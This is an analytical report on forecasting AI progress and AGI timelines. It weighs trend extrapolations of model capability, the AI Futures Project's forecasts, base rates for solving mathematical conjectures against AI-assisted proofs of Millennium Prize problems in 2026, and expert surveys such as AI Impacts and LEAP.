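Epoch AI looked for a similar acceleration in four measures of AI capability. Progress sped up on three around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no change of pace. WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and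 Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, the speed-up may have come mainly in the kinds of task that developers were training for.

The largest apparent acceleration is in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

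At the new rate, nine months bring as much improvement as about five years did at the old one. That is a large change of pace, but less than half of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. The steeper line also covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models. Farmer and Lafond's formula was built for yearly costs, but the same reasoning applies here. A forecast that extends the steeper line two years ahead covers a much longer period than the data it is based on, so most of its error will come from the estimated slope.

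The loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a matching record for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Two broader indexes of capability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, did not change pace when OpenAI's loss did. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, so a model that predicts single words better might gain less than expected on long tasks, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

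### A new trend or a return to the old one

When a trend steepens, the forecaster has to decide whether the new rate will last. A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit is weak evidence by itself. The cause of the change matters more, since some causes can raise the growth rate for decades and others can only bring forward a fixed amount of progress.

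*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, argues that the speed-up had a temporary cause. Developers had been using little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. If the total grows fourfold each year and the part for reinforcement learning grows tenfold, a share of 5% becomes 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three, which leaves it almost no room to grow. The essay therefore predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year, the rate the essay had reported, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

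The bend in OpenAI's loss may also have a temporary cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem in early 2026, and then released two years of research gains at once. On this account, the slow years made the earlier slope too shallow and the catch-up made the later one too steep. Over the whole period since GPT-3.5, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one. A forecaster who finds this account convincing should use a rate closer to that average. The explanation relies on public remarks and outside estimates of training schedules, so OpenAI could confirm or refute it by publishing more of its data.

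Looking at each company separately can also help explain why progress sped up. In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist examined Epoch AI's index and found that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their speed of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. The comment suggests that Anthropic may have started using reinforcement learning on a large scale a year after OpenAI did. Many people attributed Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with the research, which could keep accelerating progress. The similar size of the two changes favours the reinforcement learning explanation, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused OpenAI's speed-up.

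The decision changes a forecast by years. The next table presents new calculations that extend the time horizon to a month of full-time human work (about 167 hours) and to a year (about 2,000 hours).

| Assumption | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every 7 months | June 2028 | July 2030 |
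| Return to the line from one hour in March 2025, doubling every 7 months | July 2029 | August 2031 |

The last row follows the straight-line model that Farmer and Lafond rejected, in which a bad period must follow an unusually good one. The horizon would have to stay at 27 hours until the end of 2027 for the old line to catch up. Developers don't lose the methods they have discovered, so such a pause is plausible only if the reading of 27 hours is far too high. The first two rows are the realistic options, and a forecaster who is unsure between them can give some probability to each.

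Neither row gives a date for AGI. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a computer can't score. To get a date, a forecaster has to judge what an AI with a horizon of a month or a year could do.

### From trends to dates at the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed attempt at this step. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its first model, the group chose a time horizon for this milestone and estimated when AI would reach it.

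In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had become dissatisfied with its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the date enormously.

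They therefore added two other trends, the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is then

5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

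which gives May 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift, and the evidence for that is poor. Staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.2 and the other inputs unchanged, the date moves to about May 2029.

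Time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates in the full model, which the three forecasters found encouraging. But they chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their final medians for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Although they shared a model and its data, they differed widely about how late it might come, with Lifland giving a one in ten chance that it would come after October 2070.

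Three months later the group moved its forecasts sharply earlier. METR had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. On 10 November they all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. A company with such AI would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

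| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if AI can rapidly improve its own software | some time in 2027 |
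| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

These dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because several depend on METR's assessment of one company. The last date is also the least secure. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Keeping only the simulations that contain such a speed-up is the right way to update if the model is sound and something unlikely has happened, but such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the model. The group looked for what had gone wrong, but calls this analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no firm conclusion.

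The public evidence behind the November update is thin. Lifland and colleagues call METR's assessment their most important source, and warn that their own hurried work may contain errors and that staff may overstate how much AI helps them. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore cannot check the number that moved the forecasts most.

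The economist Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but he later decided that people were reacting too strongly to them. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic's greater computing power for experiments probably caused part of the speed-up. Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only AI research, so its results don't show whether an AI that excels there would soon match experts in every other field. This objection applies less to the group's date for a Superhuman AI Researcher than to its 35% to 65% chance of an AI that beats top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

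## Open mathematical problems as a test of base rates

A mathematical conjecture has no performance record to extrapolate, because it stays open until somebody proves or disproves it. However, mathematicians usually know when someone posed a conjecture, and unsolved conjectures remain on record. In 2026, AI systems helped settle several famous conjectures within months of each other, so forecasters can compare a base rate published years earlier with what happened.

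### How long conjectures stay open

Davidson's rate of about 1/170 per year for notable conjectures comes from AI Impacts. As Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when each was proposed and, where applicable, resolved. It updated the list in 2020.

AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier estimator to account for conjectures that were still open. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose mathematicians solved three of five conjectures after 20, 80 and 100 years, and the other two are still open after 50 and 150 years. At 20 years, one of the five is solved, which leaves 80% open. The conjecture that is only 50 years old then drops out of the count, since nobody knows whether it will still be open at 80. At 80 years, one of the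 remaining three is solved, which leaves 80% × 2/3, or 53%, open. At 100 years, one of the last two is solved, which leaves 27% open. The median wait is therefore 100 years, compared with 80 for the solved conjectures alone.

The curve for the real conjectures closely follows an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years. About half are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. Such a curve implies a constant hazard rate:

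ln 2 / 117 ≈ 1/170 per year

On this evidence, a conjecture open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as one posed last week. If conjectures differed greatly in difficulty, the easy ones would be solved first and older ones would be solved at a lower rate, but the data closely fit a constant rate and show no clear sign of such a decline.

Bergal warns that the sample contains only conjectures that people remember. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the rate too high. Unusually hard conjectures may also become more famous, which would make the rate too low. The last hundred years of the curve are especially uncertain because they contain few data points. The group had to leave the final point, at 750 years, out of the fit because no conjecture was still open at that age and the fitting method takes logarithms, which are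 undefined at zero.

Davidson ranked this class last despite the quality of its data. Elsewhere in his report, he imagines a forecaster who gives little weight to hard computer science problems because AGI is more like a large collection of them than any single one. That difference may also apply to conjectures. If AGI needed ten independent results, each with a yearly chance of 1/170, the probability of having all ten after a century would be about 0.03%, compared with 45% for one result. His low ranking made little difference to his forecast, though. A first-trial probability of 1/170 would have given a 6.4% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 4.2%.

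### Forecasting the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003.

In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a top record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, explains his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

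Mayland started with the wording. AI has "substantially assisted" if five specialists would agree that its part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. He noted that people might interpret this differently. "Solved" is stricter because the Clay Institute has to recognise the solution, which requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, and the institute would have had to approve it as soon as the two years were over. Mayland therefore put the chance by 2027 at 2%. He added that the institute had taken seven years to award the prize for Perelman's proof.

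He then looked for a base rate. His interviewer suggested one solution every 25 years, since Clay had announced the problems in 2000. Mayland objected that the problems were much older than the prize, about a hundred years on average, and that only one of the seven had been solved. His figures imply a rate of about 1/700 per problem per year. This is too low, because Clay chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so none could have been solved before then. From 2000 to the end of 2025, the seven problems were open for a combined total of about 155 years, and one was solved. The resulting rate of 1/155 is close to AI Impacts' 1/170, although a single success is a very weak basis for any rate.

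Mayland was unsure how much to infer from AI's scores on mathematics tests. The hardest questions in FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, seemed closer to the prize problems than school olympiads did, but a prize problem takes deep thought over a very long time. He also saw Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for computers and the reverse, as a reason not to assume that an AI would fail to solve a problem just because people had failed for a century.

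The largest influence on Mayland's forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium Problem. Mayland had to judge whether this was a serious estimate or hype. He also thought there was a good chance of extremely powerful AI by 2040. Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed, asked why, and concluded that he was more likely to have underestimated progress than overestimated it. He settled on 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

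The table compares his answers with those of the panel and with a new calculation based on the rate of 1/170. The calculation starts at the beginning of 2026, assumes that Clay recognises a solution exactly two years after publication, and counts any solution, whether or not AI contributed.

| Forecast of a recognised solution | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 1/170 for each of six problems | about 0% | 10% | 37% |
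| LEAP experts, median | – | 20.4% | about 60% |
| LEAP superforecasters, median | – | 20.5% | – |
| Mayland | 2% | 40% | 80% |

The panel's figure for 2030 was about twice the base rate, and Mayland's was four times the base rate. Mayland guessed that the others had not given Hassabis's remark much weight, or that Clay's rules had put them off.

AI researchers expected a much longer wait. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). As Todd describes it, the question does not require a prize or a two-year wait, so Clay's rules cannot explain the late date. Todd, a writer on AI, had himself given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027. He had expected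 a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

Online forecasters were more divided. In July 2025, a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave a 55% chance of a solution between 2025 and 2029. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a stricter question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which required the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, their median forecast was December 2035.

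### Two problems in one autumn

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that blow-up is possible.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an unreleased model found a proof. On 1 September the company heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once and had a proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language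 in which a computer can check every step. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any," according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

The proof solves the problem as Clay stated it, but many specialists at first felt that it missed the point because it uses an external force designed to make the fluid blow up. Clay's problem statement allows such a force, but most researchers had been trying to do without one. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method could never work without the force.

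That objection held for about two months, until Tao (2026) announced on 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had proved blow-up without external force. They relied heavily on AI and provided a Lean version of the proof. Both forms of the problem are therefore settled.

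On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and produced roughly 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. A shorter version of about 76,000 lines has since passed independent checks.

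These were the most famous results of that autumn. In October OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) puts at 372 papers. In November Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

### Testing the rate of 1 in 170

The calculations that follow are new. Six Millennium Problems were open at the start of 2026. If each had a 1/170 chance of falling that year, the chance that at least one would fall was

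1 − (169/170)^6 ≈ 3.5%

The chance of two or more was about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

At this rate, one solution is expected about every 28 years, so a single solution in 2026 would have been only mildly surprising. Two in one year are much harder to explain by chance. Nobody chose 2026 as the test year in advance, so a fairer measure is the chance of such a year occurring at any time since 2000, which is still only about 1.4%.

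The calculation also wrongly treats the problems as independent. The same rapid improvement in AI helped with both, and OpenAI started its effort because of rumours about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work. The 3.5% figure hardly depends on this assumption, but the 0.05% figure is too low if something can raise the chances for every problem at once.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster was 99% sure that the old rate still held and gave a 1% chance that AI had raised it to 1/6 per problem. At the higher rate, two or more solutions in a year have a 26% chance. After seeing two, the forecaster should put the probability of the higher rate at

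(0.01 × 0.263) / (0.01 × 0.263 + 0.99 × 0.00051) ≈ 84%

If the alternative was a smaller rise, to 1/20, the answer is 39%. So even someone who began the year almost certain of the old rate should now seriously doubt that it applies to mathematics done with AI.

The historical base rate may still describe mathematics done without AI. AI Impacts measured how quickly people solved conjectures over several centuries, and the proofs of 2026 are not evidence that unaided mathematicians have become faster. But applying a rate per calendar year would be a mistake if the amount and kind of work done in a year had changed.

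A rough estimate shows how much this matters for Navier–Stokes. At 1/170 per year, the chance of a solution in any given 88 hours is about 0.006%. But 10,000 agents working for 88 hours put in up to 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work. If 20 mathematicians had worked on the problem at any one time since 1934, when Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalized sense, they would have done about 1,840 years of work, and the agents would have increased the total by roughly a quarter in a few days. If a trial is a 1% increase in total effort, as in one version of Davidson's forecast, the run would count as about 21 ordinary years and have a 12% chance of success.

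The figure of 20 mathematicians is an assumption, and an hour of an agent's work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. OpenAI's figures imply that each agent produced around 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) an hour, far more than anyone can write. The agents may also combine ideas that few people would bring together. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed to him completely unrelated. Counting effort instead of years therefore makes the result much less surprising, but someone using this method in advance would have had to guess how much human work an agent's hour was equivalent to.

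The new rate is much harder to estimate. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) quoted Tao's warning that AI's successes were scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures". Calculating the rate requires counting those failures in the denominator. Even OpenAI's September run does not provide that count, because the company moved its agents off the other prize problems before those attempts had clearly failed.

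The uncertainty greatly affects forecasts for the four remaining problems, which include P versus NP. At the old rate, the chance that at least one is solved in 2027 is about 2%. If each problem has a 1/20 chance of being solved that year, it is 19%, and if each has a 1/6 chance, it is 52%. The highest of these rates could be too optimistic if the two problems already solved were the easiest for AI.

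Davidson's calendar-year forecast for AGI has the same weakness, since it takes no account of how much of the research AI does.

### When a solution counts

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised either of the new solutions. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a disproof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is the kind of answer OpenAI gave, is as eligible as a proof. But a solution must first appear in a refereed publication and then survive at least two years of examination. If mathematicians generally accept it, Clay may appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them specialists, before it decides. Clay can relax some of its publication requirements if experts advise that the solution is probably correct, but this exception does not cover the two-year wait.

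The Clay Institute discussed the Riemann proof in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), Clay says a computer check alone does not satisfy the rules, and mathematicians must also understand the proof. This could take a while, since Tao put the Riemann proof last when he ranked the November results by how well mathematicians had digested them.

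The forecasts will therefore resolve very differently, although they concern the same proofs. LEAP's question for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no", and Mayland's 2% will look very accurate even though AI had helped solve two of the problems by the end of 2026. For the 2030 question to resolve as "yes", a journal would have to publish one of the solutions by the end of 2028, and Clay would have to act soon after the two-year waiting period. If recognition takes seven years, as it did for Perelman, the prize will come in about 2033, and the panel's 20% will have been closer than Mayland's 40%. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize, so its proof may never go through this process unless it appears in a suitable journal.

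The Metaculus question could stay open even longer because it requires an AI "operating independently". Whether either AI did so is debatable, since Alpöge guided Claude towards the Riemann proof and OpenAI's staff passed useful ideas between groups of agents. The question in the researchers' survey, at least as Todd describes it, was only when AI would solve such a problem. By that wording, the event happened in 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast.

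## Surveys that ask experts for dates

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 collectively gave AI an even chance of solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis by about 2050. That date was roughly 24 years too late. Forecasters still ask researchers when AGI will arrive, because few other people know the systems as well and AGI has no close precedent. The answers attract a lot of attention. The paper about the group's first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

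A survey answer differs from a base rate because each respondent has already weighed the evidence in private. Someone who says 2045 may have extended a trend line, remembered the AI winters or repeated a colleague's guess, and a forecaster cannot tell which from the date alone. Averaging the survey with a trend that most respondents had seen counts that trend twice.

### From three answers to a date

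AI Impacts ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions each time. For the 2023 version, described by Grace and colleagues, the team wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Each participant saw a random selection of the questions, and 1,714 gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team asked them to forecast when HLMI would be feasible, even if no one adopted it, and to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption".

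Half of the participants estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 10, 20 and 40 years, in the wording given in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

Suppose a researcher answers 10 years for a 10% chance, 25 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. These answers leave the chance after 15 years open, so Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to them. This is a family of curves for waiting times, with one number that sets the shape and another that sets the scale. With a shape of 3 and a scale of 9.35 years, the chance of HLMI within *t* years is

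1 − e^(−*x*)(1 + *x* + *x*²/2), where *x* = *t*/9.35

The curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after 10.3, 25.0 and 49.8 years, very close to the researcher's answers. It gives a 22% chance within 15 years. It also describes the total wait for three successive steps that take an average of 9.35 years each.

Grace and colleagues then average the respondents' probabilities for each future year, and their headline date is the year when that average reaches 50%. This can differ from the median respondent's date. For example, if three people each assume a constant yearly chance, with median waits of 10, 20 and 200 years, their average probability reaches 50% after about 25.5 years. The median respondent's wait is 20 years, and the mean of the three waits is 77 years.

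The form of the question strongly affects the answer. The averaged curve reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among people who supplied years, and after 34 among people who supplied probabilities. AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people. The gap had also appeared in the earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, and their date of 2047 depends partly on their choice to give the two equal weight.

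Dates inferred from answers to the fixed-years form can also depend heavily on the fitted curve. Someone who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 35% within 40 has not said when the chance reaches 50%. A constant yearly chance fits all three answers to within a percentage point, and so does a log-logistic curve, which has a longer tail. The two curves reach 50% after about 65 and 70 years respectively, but they reach 90% after about 215 and 500 years. A forecaster can therefore put some trust in this person's inferred median but very little in the later dates.

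### How the dates moved

Earlier surveys used other definitions. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited researchers in AI and its theory to fill in a short questionnaire, which *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reprints. They used the weaker definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks.

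| Survey | Event | Year with a 50% chance | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 38 |
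| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 24 |

The first row gives an earlier date than the next three, probably in part because its event is easier to achieve. Only the three AI Impacts rows use the same question, so only they show a trend. Even in those rows, small corrections can move a date by a year. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first reported 2059, then changed it to 2060 after corrections to the code and data.

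Between 2016 and 2022, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38. Six years of that drop were time passing, so researchers as a group kept almost the same date, moving it from 2061 to 2060. This doesn't fit the joke that AGI is always a fixed number of years away.

The date then moved 13 years earlier in one year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. AI Impacts had also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. The change was too large to be an effect of the question's form, because even the people who gave probabilities for fixed years, the more cautious group, predicted a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined figure for 2022.

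Forecasts for particular abilities changed much less than those for HLMI. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 narrower tasks, and the expected dates for these moved earlier by an average of one year, though eleven moved later. Most of the tasks were expected within ten years, so a large shift was hardly possible, but the HLMI forecast also moved more as a proportion of the expected wait. Researchers seem to have changed their minds mainly about how far the new systems would generalise.

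The 2024 survey had fewer participants. Its report, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expectations did not return to the old dates.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 774 participants about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI. Full automation means that unaided machines can do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, the definition concerns feasibility, not adoption. The averaged curve reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI.

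The two dates are very hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Full automation should come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi called the survey "full of contradictions" and argued that this gap makes little sense.

The gap appears in other years too. In 2022 the dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers for full automation of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%, whereas the averaged curve for HLMI reached 50% after 45 years.

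Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but offer several possible explanations. The first concerns disruption. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues normally, so answers about occupations might allow for wars and other disasters. But the disasters would have to be very likely. The occupations curve stands at 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, so suppose it reaches 20% by 2047. If HLMI has a 50% chance by then without disruption, disruption would have to prevent it with a probability of

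1 − 20/50 = 60%

Few people think a catastrophe of that size is more likely than not within 24 years, so this can explain only part of the gap.

The order of questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, participants estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do everything. Participants most often named occupations in their own field, with 91 answers in the "computer and mathematical" category, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners.

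People may also interpret the words differently, since "tasks" can bring to mind computer work, whereas "occupations" include lifting patients and repairing roofs. Despite the instructions, some participants may have thought about when employers would replace their staff. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the survey at a time for a random half of the participants, for example by leaving out the questions about surgeons and truck drivers.

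A forecaster who quotes only 2047 is choosing the earlier of two answers to almost the same question. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data and combined the two answers, which gave a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A gamma curve fitted through those two points for this report reaches 50% in about 2070.

Adamczewski's result also shows how much the forecast depends on how the answers are processed. By 2048 the published HLMI curve is at 50% or more and the occupations curve is at 10% or more, so a simple average of the two would be at least 30%. Adamczewski used the same answers and got 20%. He explains that the analyst must use judgement in fitting a curve to each response and in combining the curves. When opinions vary this widely, a few very confident respondents can shift the mean, so choosing between a mean and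 a median can change the result considerably.

### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

AI Impacts never has to decide whether HLMI has arrived, but an organisation that wants to score its forecasters does, and experts may disagree about the answer. To deal with this, the Forecasting Research Institute asks members of its LEAP panel, on some questions, to forecast what other panelists will say in the future. It can then reward those whose forecasts come closest.

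This method led to a dispute in 2025. In the first wave of questions, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched reality. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario. The institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

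Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%. The 23% is ambiguous in the same way. One panelist may be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another may think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both should answer 23%, but only the second thinks that most of the panel might choose the rapid scenario.

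Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, at first defended calling the numbers probabilities, arguing that the method draws on the wisdom of crowds. He did agree to add that each scenario was only a "best match". By 2 December 2025 the institute had gone further and changed both the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

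Bouchard also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists who expected AI to stagnate had no option that described their view, and the options might have led others to expect more progress. Murphy replied that the slow scenario was still the best match for stagnation, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. To find out whether the choice of scenarios changed people's answers, researchers would need to ask a second version of the question with a different range of scenarios.

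The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in the eighth wave of its survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this to happen, if it did. The first answer avoids the problem with vote shares because it is a real probability, although it is the probability of agreement about AGI rather than of AGI itself.

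The definition requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as human labour. The 90th percentile is based on human performance in 2025, so professionals who improve with the help of AI do not raise the threshold.

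The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement before 2100. Assuming agreement happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the expert figures by 80% gives the overall probabilities in the next table. The yearly chances are the constant rates that would produce those probabilities, assuming no agreement before the end of 2026. All of these figures are new calculations that combine the median answers to separate questions, so they may not match any one panelist's views.

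| By the end of | Chance that most of the panel agrees AGI exists | Yearly chance since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
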